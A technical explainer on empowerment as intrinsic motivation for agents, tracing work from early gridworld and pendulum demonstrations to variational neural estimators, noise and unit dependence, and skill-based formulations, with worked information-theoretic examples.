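# What deep variational empowerment agents do in physics simulators and on real robots

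## Empowerment and the small-world demonstrations

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. An agent is anything that senses and acts in a loop, such as a robot, a simulated animal or a marker that a program moves around a grid. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a form of intrinsic motivation, a signal that gives an agent something to pursue when nobody has set it a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward that a person usually has to write. An empowerment agent needs no such reward. It estimates how much influence it would have from each state within reach and heads for the states where it would have the most.

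For about ten years, empowerment was practical only in small worlds. Most were gridworlds, where an agent moves from cell to cell on a board of squares, and a few were simple mechanical systems. From 2015 on, neural networks made larger problems approachable, and researchers have since trained empowerment agents in physics simulators and tried some on real machines. People based their expectations of those agents largely on the small worlds, so the early results are the natural baseline.

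Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv first argued for empowerment on biological grounds in *Empowerment*, a 2005 conference paper. They wanted a single quantity that could stand in for many specific ones, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group or a person's bank balance. More of any of these gives its owner more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to count mobility, the number of moves open to them. Evolution works mostly through death, which is a sparse and wasteful signal, and a local measure of options might guide an animal during its life.

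### From mutual information to empowerment

The definition rests on information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty: for a variable X with probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between an action A and a later state S′ it is

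I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′),

where H(A | S′) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one has seen the state. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, each equally often, and then looks at a lamp. If one button always turns the lamp on and the other always turns it off, the lamp gives away the button completely, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If the lamp shows the wrong state one time in ten, the figure falls to about 0.37. If both buttons turn the lamp on, it is zero.

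These figures depend on how often the agent presses each button. Channel capacity removes that dependence because it is the highest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution achieves. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why the maximum matters with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. An agent that picks evenly among the 100 almost always lands in the first state. The mutual information is then only about 0.05 nats, even though the agent can choose between two states. The maximizing distribution puts half its weight on the last action and gives ln 2 nats.

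Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to the agent's own sensors. For n steps from a state s,

E(s) = max over ω of I(A₁…Aₙ; S′ | s),

where ω is a distribution over sequences of n actions and S′ is what the agent senses at the end. In a world without chance the formula becomes a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, derive the result in a few lines: each action sequence has exactly one outcome, the best ω makes all reachable outcomes equally likely, and empowerment is the logarithm of how many there are.

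Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv open the experiments in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, with an agent on an endless empty grid. At each step the agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. It can reach any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two, and 2n² + 2n + 1 after n. For five steps the count is 61, so the agent's empowerment is ln 61, about 4.11 nats, wherever it stands. (The early papers use base-2 logarithms and report 5.93 bits; one bit is 0.69 nats.) There are 3,125 five-step sequences, but most end in the same cells as others, and empowerment here depends only on the number of distinct end cells. If the agent were instead in the corner of a large walled room, it could reach only 21 cells in five steps, and its empowerment would drop to about 3.04 nats.

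When outcomes are random, one action sequence can end in several places, so counting no longer works. The standard tool is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from an even distribution over action sequences and repeatedly shifts probability toward those whose outcomes differ most from the rest, until the mutual information stops rising. But it has to consider every sequence, and with five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 30 billion of fifteen.

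A state in which all actions have the same result has zero empowerment. Death is such a state, because a dead agent's actions change nothing it can sense, so an agent that seeks empowerment should avoid dying even without a penalty for it. Nearly all of the early work computed open-loop empowerment, which considers action sequences that the agent fixes in advance. Closed-loop empowerment instead considers policies that react to what happens along the way. Salge and colleagues guessed in their survey that the two would differ little in most scenarios and that the closed-loop version would take much more computation.

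### One distribution to measure, another to travel

The source distribution ω, which achieves the maximum, is used only to measure a state by describing what the agent could do from there. It is easy to confuse with the behavior policy, which is separate and determines what the agent actually does.

In the middle of an empty room, the source distribution and the behavior policy lead to different actions. The source distribution makes every cell within the horizon equally likely, so an agent that acted on it would leave the middle at once and drift toward the walls as readily as anywhere else. The behavior policy compares the empowerment of the neighboring cells with that of the current one. None is higher, so the agent stays where it is.

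Most of the small-world agents used the simplest such policy, a greedy one. For each available action, the agent predicts the next state and computes its empowerment, then takes the action with the highest value. Mohamed and Rezende listed other ways to turn empowerment into behavior in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). An agent can treat empowerment as a reward and plan for its long-run total, or use changes in empowerment to supplement another reward. It can also act directly according to the source distribution, but its behavior will then vary widely because that distribution is meant to spread the agent evenly over all the states it can reach. They left the choice as an open research question and used the greedy rule as their simplest planner.

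An agent that has reached the available state with the highest empowerment may stay there and do nothing, so a lack of movement does not by itself mean that the method has failed.

### Central positions and movable boxes

The maze is the oldest benchmark. Klyubin and colleagues built a 10×10 maze, gave the agent a sensor for its own position, and computed the empowerment of every cell at horizons of one, two, five and ten steps. In five steps, the agent could reach 11 cells from the least empowered cell and 46 from the most empowered. They then compared the ten-step values with the average shortest path from each cell to all the others. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short average paths, so a local calculation identified cells that were central to the whole maze.

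This evidence consists of maps, and no agent walked the maze. A greedy agent could stop at a cell with higher empowerment than its immediate neighbors but not the highest overall. The link between local options and global position also does not hold everywhere. In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv extended the comparison to other networks of states and found a strong correlation, but Salge and colleagues stress that counterexamples are easy to build because nothing beyond the horizon affects the calculation. At the time, nobody had characterized the worlds in which the correlation holds.

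A companion experiment placed a box on the empty grid. An immovable box blocks some paths, so empowerment next to it falls slightly, from 61 reachable outcomes to as few as 58. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as many as 221 distinct combinations of agent and box position. This increase disappears if the agent senses only its own position, and the empowerment map is then as flat as if there were no box.

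Jung and colleagues found something similar in the taxi domain, a standard 5×5 test world in which a taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them elsewhere. Each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Three-step empowerment rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination. It rose because pick-up and drop-off began to have an effect there, although neither place had been specified as a goal.

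### Upright balance

Jung and colleagues mainly studied continuous motion. Their simplest system was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift the pole in one go, so the pole had to swing back and forth to gather energy. The state consisted of the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent could choose from five torques, looked three choices ahead and knew the equations of motion. By greedily maximizing empowerment, it swung the pole up and held it upright, along nearly the same path as a controller optimized specifically for that task by dynamic programming.

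The agent ends up balancing upright because its choices matter most there. Near the top, gravity amplifies small differences in torque, so the same few actions lead to more widely separated states than they do near the bottom, where gravity pulls the outcomes back together.

A simulated bicycle with four state variables gave a comparable result. The bicycle counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees, and after that no action had any effect. The empowerment agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans and roll rates, and in many of the failures no controller could have prevented the fall.

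The third system, the acrobot, provides less clear evidence than the pendulum and the bicycle. It resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can exert force only at the hips. With a five-step horizon, the agent swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there. Its three actions were two full-strength torques and a ready-made balancing controller. The controller works only near the handstand, and elsewhere it saturates and duplicates one of the torques. The agent therefore had three distinct actions only near the handstand, and this design choice may account for some of the pull toward it.

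All three systems also needed artificial noise. In a continuous world without noise, any two different actions lead to states that differ at least slightly, so every action counts as distinct and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues blurred outcomes with Gaussian noise and chose its size for each system by trial and error, because they knew of no other method. Too little noise makes all states look equally good, and too much hides the effects of the actions.

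In a second pendulum experiment, the agent began without the equations of motion. It learned to predict the next state with Gaussian processes, a regression method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and it rated actions more highly when their results were uncertain. Its behavior settled after 3 episodes of 500 steps. R-MAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that was explicitly penalized for not being upright, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. Part of that gap comes from the model rather than empowerment, since Gaussian processes generalize between nearby states and R-MAX's grid does not. R-MAX also ended up doing better than the empowerment agent on the penalty it was trained to minimize.

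Jung and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks are survival tasks, in which the sensible goal is to avoid states where the agent's actions no longer have any effect. Empowerment would be of no use for holding the pole at an oblique angle.

### Rebuilding a block world

In the maze and the pendulum, an agent can only change its own position or motion. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) asked whether empowerment would also lead an agent to alter its surroundings. They built a three-dimensional world of earth blocks, loosely modeled on Minecraft. The agent could walk in four directions, take or place a block in six, destroy the block it carried, or wait.

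Twelve actions over a horizon of fifteen steps give about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, so Salge and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random for each state evaluated and counted the distinct locations where the agent ended up. The agent had an exact model of the world. Sampling made the estimates slightly random, which helped because a greedy agent can otherwise get stuck when every individual action looks like a small loss.

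The first experiment ran the same controller in three bodies for 1,000 turns, in a world only 3 cells wide, 3 deep and 8 high. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and piled the earth into rough staircases, which let it move quickly between levels. An agent that could fly treated blocks as obstacles and cleared them away. An agent that could do neither mostly stayed where it was, because it could never have climbed out of a hole. Its empowerment estimate still included the cells it might reach by digging, although it never dug, which shows that the source distribution used for the estimate can differ from the agent's behavior policy.

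The next demonstration added lava, which kills an agent in any adjacent cell. In one layout, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the world. The agent typically picked up a block from a safe spot, placed it over the stream and crossed, usually almost immediately. Carrying the block and placing it over the lava each increased the number of places the agent could reach within fifteen steps, so it had a reason to take each action without planning to build a bridge.

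In another layout the lava spread across the surface from a corner. The agent usually raised a small island and stood on it, but in some runs it dug a sealed cave and extended it into tunnels, and in others it stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. In about 50 trials no agent died. Salge and colleagues point out that a plain penalty for touching lava would also have produced an agent that avoids it. It is more interesting that the same measure, unchanged, also produced the staircases, the bridge and the caves.

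### Keys, lava and a predator

Earlier methods required either a list of all states or a model that could predict them. Mohamed and Rezende replaced exact calculation with a neural-network estimate learned from experience. They first checked the estimate in worlds small enough for both methods, with at most 400 states, images of 20×20 pixels and a horizon of five steps. Both methods' maps of empowerment peaked in the middle of an open room, at the center of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a two-room world. In the two-room world, the learned values explained about 90% of the variation in the exact ones.

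When the box experiment was repeated from images, empowerment again fell near a fixed box and rose near a movable one. The images showed the box, so nobody had to decide whether the sensor should include it. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a corridor and in a maze, both with advancing lava, the agent walled itself off with bricks. In the last experiment, the agent and a predator were spheres rolling around in a simple physics simulation. Whenever the predator caught the agent, the agent was sent to a random spot. Empowerment was highest far from the predator, and the agent learned to flee.

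The evidence is strongest for the room maps, which Mohamed and Rezende compare numerically with the exact answer. For the lava and the predator, they show individual runs and videos, which establish that the behavior can occur but give little evidence of how reliably it does. The predator scene is still an early step from grids to continuous physics, though a modest one because its actions are two-dimensional pushes on a ball.

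### What made the small worlds easy

The most obvious advantage of these worlds is their small size. The maze has 100 positions, the taxi world has 500 states, and the pendulum's state can be described with two numbers, compared with dozens for a simulated walking body. Researchers can compute empowerment for every state in such worlds, or for every state the agent might enter next, and check the answer by eye.

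The agents also had little to learn about the effects of their actions. Salge and colleagues gave their agent an exact simulator. Jung and colleagues used the true equations in most of their experiments, and the only model their agent had to learn was of a single swinging pole. A bad model distorts the empowerment estimate, because an agent that cannot predict the results of its actions may underestimate its control and avoid places where it would have had plenty.

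The demonstrations used short horizons, from three to fifteen steps, which were enough because the interesting things were close by, as in a world three cells wide. The pendulum moves smoothly, so even a brief look ahead shows which direction is better. In a larger world, a useful tool may be twenty steps away, where it has no effect on a five-step calculation. A longer horizon does not fully solve this. With 100 steps in a 100-cell maze, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all states score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that can do everything have no reason to prefer one state over another.

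The least visible advantage was that the experimenters decided what counted as an outcome. In both the maze and the block world it was position, which is a large part of why the block-world agent built things that improved its mobility. In the control tasks, the hand-tuned noise played the same role. These choices were reasonable, but they carried information about which differences matter. If an agent could instead sense every action it had ever taken, all its action sequences would be distinguishable, and empowerment would again be flat. Despite better methods, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still restricts the variables over which it computes empowerment, because an agent may otherwise score well by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless.

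### What people came to expect

Ji and colleagues say the theory predicts survival, resource gathering and environment modification. They call these predictions "empirically-elusive" and note that most earlier work stayed with worlds small enough to tabulate. The mazes and control tasks suggest further expectations, bringing the total to six, and the small worlds support some of these better than others.

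- Keeping away from walls and traps. This follows almost directly from counting reachable states, and exact maps confirm it in several layouts.
- Balancing. The pendulum and the bicycle support it well, the acrobot less so, and all of them had a known model and hand-set noise.
- Surviving. Zero empowerment after death gives a clear theoretical reason, and the roughly 50 lava trials without a death are the best numerical evidence.
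- Gathering resources. This is the weakest of the six. It rests mainly on the analogies with sugar and money. The agent drawn to a key comes closest, but a key is a single object with a single use, and no agent in these experiments built up a stock of anything.
- Using objects. Empowerment rises near boxes, keys and passengers, provided that the agent can sense them and that they lie within its horizon.
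- Modifying the environment. The block-world agents did this repeatedly and in ways that suited their bodies, with an exact simulator and a measure that counted only where they could go.

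## How neural networks estimate empowerment

In a small world, a program can list every outcome and compute empowerment directly. A simulated body with many joints has far too many outcomes for that, so researchers estimate empowerment instead. The most common method trains a network to predict what an agent did from where it started and where it ended up. If the predictions are accurate, different actions led to recognizably different outcomes, which means that the agent had influence.

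### Why exact calculation fails in continuous spaces

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm compares every action sequence with every other. According to Jung and colleagues, the computation for one round scales with the square of the number of sequences, times the number of random outcomes sampled for each. Their pendulum had five torques and a horizon of three choices, which makes 125 sequences and 15,625 comparisons per sample. The algorithm is already impractical for a two-legged walker with four motors. With only five settings per motor, there would be 625 joint actions, about 244 million sequences of three actions, and some 60 quadrillion comparisons per sample. Real torques vary continuously, so even this would be a crude approximation.

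Rich sensors cause a similar explosion. Mohamed and Rezende point out that the exact method also enumerates states, and that a black-and-white 20×20-pixel image can take 2⁴⁰⁰ values, a number with 121 digits.

Most of the difficulty comes from one term. Mutual information is the average of

ln [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ].

The numerator is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, which a simulator or a learned model can supply. The denominator is the probability of ending in s′ when the action comes from the source distribution ω:

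p(s′ | s) = ∫ ω(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) da.

This integral runs over all possible actions. A program would have to evaluate it for every outcome each time it adjusted ω to find the maximum.

*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) approximates the integral without sampling. It assumes that all the distributions are Gaussian and passes the mean and variance of the actions through the network that predicts the next state, which gives a single Gaussian for p(s′ | s). On a pendulum with known dynamics, this method correctly gave the upright position the highest empowerment. But a single Gaussian is a poor description when different actions lead to separate places. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) illustrates this with two separate clusters of outcomes. The fitted Gaussian is centered between them, where the agent never ends up.

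### A lower bound from guessing the action

Mutual information is symmetric, so the calculation can also run backward, from the outcome to the action, which is often easier. In a gridworld, an agent in the middle of a room could move to any of four neighboring cells, but once it has moved, only one action could have caused the move.

The derivation starts from the definition

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

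The first term is easy to compute because the agent chooses the source distribution itself. The second is harder:

H(A | S′, s) = −E[ ln p(a | s, s′) ].

Here E is an average over actions drawn from ω and the outcomes that follow them. The distribution p(a | s, s′) gives the true probability of each action, given the start and end states. In general nobody knows it, so a decoder q(a | s, s′), usually a neural network, takes its place. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm changes nothing:

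ln p(a | s, s′) = ln q(a | s, s′) + ln [ p(a | s, s′) / q(a | s, s′) ].

The average of the last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Putting everything back into the definition gives

I(A; S′ | s) = E[ ln q(a | s, s′) − ln ω(a | s) ] + E[ KL( p(a | s, s′) ‖ q(a | s, s′) ) ].

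Because the KL term cannot be negative, leaving it out can only lower the total:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ E[ ln q(a | s, s′) − ln ω(a | s) ].

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this variational lower bound in 2003. The gap between the bound and the true mutual information equals the expected KL divergence between the true distribution of actions and the decoder's estimate of it.

The gap can be calculated for the two-button lamp that errs one time in ten, where the mutual information is 0.37 nats. A decoder that assigns 90% probability to the button the lamp indicates is exactly right, so the bound is also 0.37. A decoder that assigns 99% to that button is overconfident, and its rare mistakes lower the bound to 0.22. A decoder that always assigns 50% to each button gives a bound of zero, although the agent's influence is the same in all three cases.

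The bound is practical because it depends on the world's dynamics only through an average. The agent can estimate that average by acting and recording what happens, without calculating the probability of any outcome. Training the decoder is ordinary supervised learning, with the agent's action as the correct answer. The bound is guaranteed only for averages over fresh experience, so a decoder that has memorized its training examples can score above the true value on them.

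A poor source also lowers the estimate, even if the decoder is perfect. A low estimate for a state may therefore mean that the agent has little influence there, or only that the networks have not yet learned much about that state. An agent that seeks states with high estimates can end up avoiding some states only because its networks have not learned enough about them.

### Learning from experience alone

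Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm uses no model of the world. It alternates between improving the decoder and improving the source. The decoder predicts each action in a sequence from the start state, the end state and the previous action.

For any given decoder, the best source has a known form:

ω*(a | s) = exp( β u(s, a) ) / Z(s), where u(s, a) = E[ ln q(a | s, s′) ].

Here a stands for a whole sequence, and u(s, a) is the decoder's average score for it. The score is close to zero if the decoder nearly always recognizes the sequence and strongly negative if the decoder confuses it with others, so recognizable sequences get more weight. Z(s) is the sum of exp(β u(s, a)) over all sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant β comes from a limit on the source's entropy, which Mohamed and Rezende added because the problem can otherwise diverge, for example when the variance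 of a Gaussian source keeps growing.

With this source, the empowerment estimate is ln Z(s) / β. The lamp example confirms this with β = 1. If the lamp always reveals the button, both scores are zero, Z is 2 and the estimate is ln 2. If the lamp reveals nothing, the decoder can do no better than 50%, both scores are −ln 2, Z is 1 and the estimate is zero. If the lamp errs one time in ten, the estimate is again 0.37.

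Computing Z would still mean adding up every possible sequence. Mohamed and Rezende avoid the sum with regression. One network, h(a | s), represents the source in a form that is easy to sample from, and another produces a single number ψ(s) for each state. Training reduces the squared error

( β ln q(a | s, s′) − ln h(a | s) − ψ(s) )².

The two networks together learn to predict the decoder's score. Because the probabilities in h must add up to one, h can capture only how the score varies from one sequence to another. ψ(s) captures the overall level and approaches ln Z(s) during training. After training, a single pass through the second network gives a state's empowerment, ψ(s) / β.

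In each round, the agent reads its state, draws an action sequence from the source, carries it out and records where it ends up. It then updates the decoder, the source and, when the input is an image, the image-processing network. The computation required grows linearly with the horizon and the number of actions, whereas the exact method requires computation that grows exponentially with the horizon.

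Without a model, the agent must try action sequences in the environment itself. If it rarely tries a sequence, the decoder has few examples to learn from. The agent also cannot calculate how a slightly different action would have changed the outcome, so the source is trained only on the decoder's scores for sequences the agent has already tried.

### Learning through a dynamics model

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) uses the same bound but adds a differentiable dynamics model, meaning one can compute how a small change in the action changes the predicted next state.

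To use this, they write each random action as a smooth function of the source network's outputs and some separate noise:

a = μ(s) + σ(s) ε,

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The model produces the next state in a similar way. An unbroken chain of smooth functions now runs from the source, through the predicted outcome, to the decoder's score. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can follow that chain and work out how each weight in the source affects the bound. The source can then widen its range of actions as long as the decoder can still tell them apart. If wider actions only push harder against a wall, the decoder cannot distinguish them and the widening stops paying off.

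Karl and colleagues argue that the model-free version lacks this coupling. Without a path through the dynamics, changing the source can improve the bound only by making the source more random. Mohamed and Rezende therefore need the entropy limit, and they connect the source to the decoder through the squared error instead.

The algorithm trains the source, the decoder and the behavior policy together:

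1. The behavior policy controls an imagined agent inside the model for T steps.
2. At every state along the way, the source draws one action, the model predicts its result, and the score ln q(a | s, s′) − ln ω(a | s) estimates the empowerment of that state. The imagined agent does not follow this side branch.
3. The algorithm adds up the scores. One update changes the source and the decoder to raise the total, and another changes the behavior policy to raise it.

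A further term keeps the policy close to a standard normal distribution, so that it does not settle early on a poor solution.

Because the gradient passes through all T imagined steps, this policy, unlike a greedy one, can move through states of low empowerment to reach states of higher empowerment later. Once training ends, the agent no longer computes empowerment and runs only the policy, a small network that takes a fixed amount of time per decision, which makes real-time control possible. Karl and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, on balls in a box and on a two-legged walker.

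The pendulum experiments used the true equations of motion. The other experiments used a model trained on recorded sensor readings and controls, so the bound applies to the world as the model represents it. If the model has not learned that a wall stops a ball, the estimate will count pushes into the wall as influence.

Both algorithms separate the source, which probes a state, from the policy, which acts. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes this split as standard in empowerment-based controllers but treats it as a discrepancy, and proposes a method that unifies probing and acting.

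### One step or many

In one-step empowerment, the decoder predicts a single action from the next state. In n-step empowerment, it predicts the whole sequence of n actions from only the state n steps later. Mohamed and Rezende used five steps. Karl and colleagues mostly used one-step empowerment and added it up along the policy's path, which takes less computation but measures a different quantity from n-step empowerment.

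Adding up one-step empowerment can overestimate empowerment over several steps. On an endless empty grid with five actions, one-step empowerment is ln 5 everywhere, so the sum over five steps is about 8.05 nats. True five-step empowerment is 4.11 nats, because many routes end in the same cell.

The sum can also miss influence entirely, as Belikov shows with a small example. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. The screen shows 0 until the second choice, then shows 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. The first choice has no visible effect on its own. To an observer who has forgotten the first choice, the second has no visible effect either, because the screen is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whichever option the agent picks. One-step empowerment is therefore zero at both steps, but two-step empowerment is ln 2 because the agent can decide what the screen finally shows.

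A summed one-step reward can still lead an agent to a distant place if single actions have more effect there. It does not reward the agent for reaching a place where only a combination of actions has more effect. Karl and colleagues found that the two versions produced similar results for a pendulum and a single ball in a box, where each action has an immediate visible effect.

### A ball on a line

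A ball on a line is simple enough to work out by hand. Each action a is a push that moves the ball by a distance a. The source can vary its pushes with a variance of at most P = 1. The sensor reports the new position with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

s′ = s + a + noise.

This is a Gaussian channel. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy 0.5 ln(2πe v), and no other distribution with the same variance has more, so the best source is Gaussian too. The sensed position has variance P + σ². If the push is known, only the noise variance σ² remains. Subtracting the second entropy from the first gives the empowerment:

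E = 0.5 ln(2πe(P + σ²)) − 0.5 ln(2πe σ²) = 0.5 ln(1 + P/σ²).

With noise of 0.1, this is 0.5 ln 101, or about 2.31 nats, equivalent to choosing freely among ten distinct outcomes. With noise of 0.01, it is about 4.61 nats, equivalent to a hundred outcomes.

Now suppose that the ball rests against a wall on its right, so every rightward push leaves it in place. The best source then puts nearly all its weight on leftward pushes. There are about half as many distinguishable outcomes, so empowerment falls by roughly ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from 2.31 to about 1.6 with the coarser sensor and from 4.61 to about 3.9 with the finer one. With the finer sensor, a source that kept pushing left and right equally often would lose about 2 nats, because half its pushes would leave the ball in place.

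A ball controlled to maximize empowerment therefore moves away from the wall. Three units out, only about one push in a thousand would reach the wall, and beyond that distance empowerment barely changes. On a short line with a wall at each end, empowerment is highest at the center. On a long line, it is nearly constant across a wide middle region, so maximizing it doesn't drive the ball to the exact center unless empowerment is calculated over several pushes.

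The bound also depends on the decoder's precision. If a decoder centers its guesses correctly but always reports a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 1.17 nats when the sensor noise is 0.1 and 1.19 nats when it is 0.01. Making the sensor ten times more precise barely raises the bound, because the decoder's reported uncertainty is already much larger than the sensor noise.

### Without noise, no finite value

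As σ shrinks toward zero, 0.5 ln(1 + P/σ²) grows without limit. Each tenfold reduction in σ adds another 2.30 nats. With no noise, one can calculate the push from the exact position to any number of decimal places, so empowerment is infinite.

Removing the noise also eliminates the ranking of states. At any small positive noise level, empowerment is about ln 2 higher at the center than at the wall. At zero noise, it is infinite in both places because leftward pushes alone can carry unlimited information, so maximizing empowerment gives no reason to move the ball away from the wall.

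Jung and colleagues added noise to their simulated systems for this reason. They interpret it as the limited resolution of an agent's sensors or actions, which a physical robot has anyway. In a simulator, someone has to choose the amount of noise, and that choice can change which state is best. For example, suppose that at one spot on the line the agent can turn two loose knobs independently, each by a tenth as much as a push moves the ball. If every reading has noise of 0.1, the knobs give 0.69 nats of empowerment and open space gives 2.31, so the agent would stay in open space. If the noise is 0.001, the knobs give 9.21 nats and open space gives 6.91, so the agent would go to the knobs.

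The units also matter if the experimenter adds the same amount of noise to every variable. A noise level of 0.1 gives 2.31 nats when position is measured in meters, but 6.91 nats when it is measured in centimeters, because the noise is then a hundred times smaller. Belikov notes that larger actions also raise the value. Pushing the ball ten times as hard raises it as much as making the sensor ten times as precise, so agents with continuous actions also need a limit on the range of those actions. Karl and colleagues impose one by squashing every action into the range the simulator allows.

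### Fixed sequences, reactive skills and two kinds of empowerment

The calculations so far have been open-loop, with actions as the input. In a closed-loop calculation, the input is a skill, a policy that reacts to each new state. A code z selects the skill and stays constant while it runs. The variational bound also works for skills, but the decoder predicts the code instead of the actions. The two versions are the same for a single step, because the agent has no time to react.

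Over longer periods, empowerment computed for actions fixed in advance can differ widely from empowerment computed for actions that respond to the current state. Suppose a ball has 100 steps to reach one of many targets, spread with variance 1, and at every step a gust shifts it by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1. If the ball fixes all of its pushes in advance, the gusts accumulate to a standard deviation of 1, and its end point carries only 0.35 nats of information about which target it chose. If it can see its position and correct its course, only the last gust goes uncorrected, and the information rises to 2.31 nats. Salge and colleagues guessed that the difference would usually be small. That may hold in a gridworld with little noise, but a walking body needs constant correction and will usually fall if it follows a long sequence of torques fixed in advance.

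Another distinction concerns what the number describes. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, define potential empowerment as the most influence that any set of skills could have from a starting state s₀:

E_pot(s₀) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | s₀).

Here Z is the skill code and π is the policy that turns each code into behavior. S₊ is the state at a random later time, with a discount factor γ that determines how far ahead the calculation looks. Effective empowerment is the same mutual information without the maximization:

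E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀), for one particular π.

Potential empowerment is a property of the state, while effective empowerment also depends on what the agent has learned to do there. If a ball in the middle of the line has two skills that push it left in the same way, its effective empowerment is zero, although its potential empowerment is as high as anywhere on the line. The distinction goes back to a 2011 doctoral thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who called effective empowerment "actualized empowerment".

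Agents that pursue these two quantities also behave differently. Ji and colleagues use the example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks potential empowerment goes to the top and stays there, because from there it can descend in any direction. An agent that maximizes effective empowerment learns a set of skills for running down the hill in different directions. Most skill-learning methods maximize effective empowerment from a fixed starting point and never learn to look for a better one.

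Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so a set of learned skills gives a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment, though the bound may be far too low if the skills are poor. The estimate also depends on how the agent picks its skill codes. Ji and colleagues prove that picking them uniformly loses no information when the codes are continuous, but can lose some when there are only a few. In their two-skill example, the best split is 40–60, and an even split lowers the information from about 0.223 to 0.216 nats.

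Some studies use a simpler quantity, the mutual information between a single action chosen by the behavior policy and a later state. Most of the baselines in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimate this quantity. It involves neither skills nor a maximum, and it depends on which actions the policy tends to choose. A policy that always takes the same action in a state scores zero there, however many other actions are available.

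### Central states and useful information

*The Geometry of Empowerment* also provides a proof of the link between empowerment and central position that the early maze maps suggested. From any state, an agent can bring about a certain set of futures, each of them a probability distribution over later states. Ji and colleagues show that potential empowerment is the radius of this set:

E_pot(s₀) = min over q of max over p of KL(p ‖ q).

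Here p ranges over the futures the agent can bring about, and q is the center that minimizes the distance to the farthest of them. A state has high potential empowerment if the agent can steer from it toward very different futures.

A state can be central in this sense without being in the middle of the map. In a 5×5 grid where a key gave access to more cells, the trained agent fetched the key before walking to the middle. In an 8×8 grid divided by a wall with a gap, empowerment over a long horizon was highest at the gap.

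Ji and colleagues also ask whether empowerment prepares an agent for tasks it does not yet know. In a world with a finite number of states, they assign every state a random reward and let the agent pick the skill that best suits those rewards. They prove that the agent's expected return is at least about half the mutual information of its skills. This supports the old idea that keeping one's options open is useful in general.

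The guarantee is only a minimum, and it cannot be used to rank states. In one example, an agent in the first state can choose between two end states with certainty, which gives an empowerment of 0.69 nats. In the second state, it can aim for any of three end states but misses about a quarter of the time, which gives only 0.39 nats. The second state offers the better average return despite its lower empowerment. The guarantee also depends on rewards that treat all states alike. If the rewards vary only in ways that the skills do not affect, the agent gains nothing from having more skills.

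In continuous worlds, mutual information does not guarantee even a minimum difference in reward between skills. Ji and colleagues construct a world in which each of an agent's K skills takes it straight to a different end point and leaves it there. The end point identifies the skill, so the mutual information is γ ln K. If all the end points lie inside a ball of radius r, the information stays the same however small r is, because the points are still distinct. But if a reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γr.

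With a million skills, γ = 0.95 and a radius of one thousandth of a unit, the agent has about 13 nats of empowerment, but its choice of skill changes the reward by less than 0.002. With a continuous range of skills, the mutual information is infinite and the reward still changes by less than 0.002. More information therefore does not guarantee more useful control, although the example is artificial and does not show how often a trained agent would learn such trivial behavior.

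### What this means for trained agents

A decoder receives exact numbers from the simulator. If the policy bends a joint by an extra ten-thousandth of a degree for each skill, the decoder can learn to detect that difference, and training will reward both networks for it. Limited numerical precision makes the information finite, but a standard double-precision number has about sixteen digits, enough for roughly 36 nats per variable, far more than any useful set of skills requires.

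A better decoder does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because the mutual information really is high and a more accurate decoder finds more of it. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues saw one version of their method overfit to small perturbations in a simulated ant, which produced high information values but no meaningful behavior. They also measured behavior separately, for example by the ant's distance from the center of its arena.

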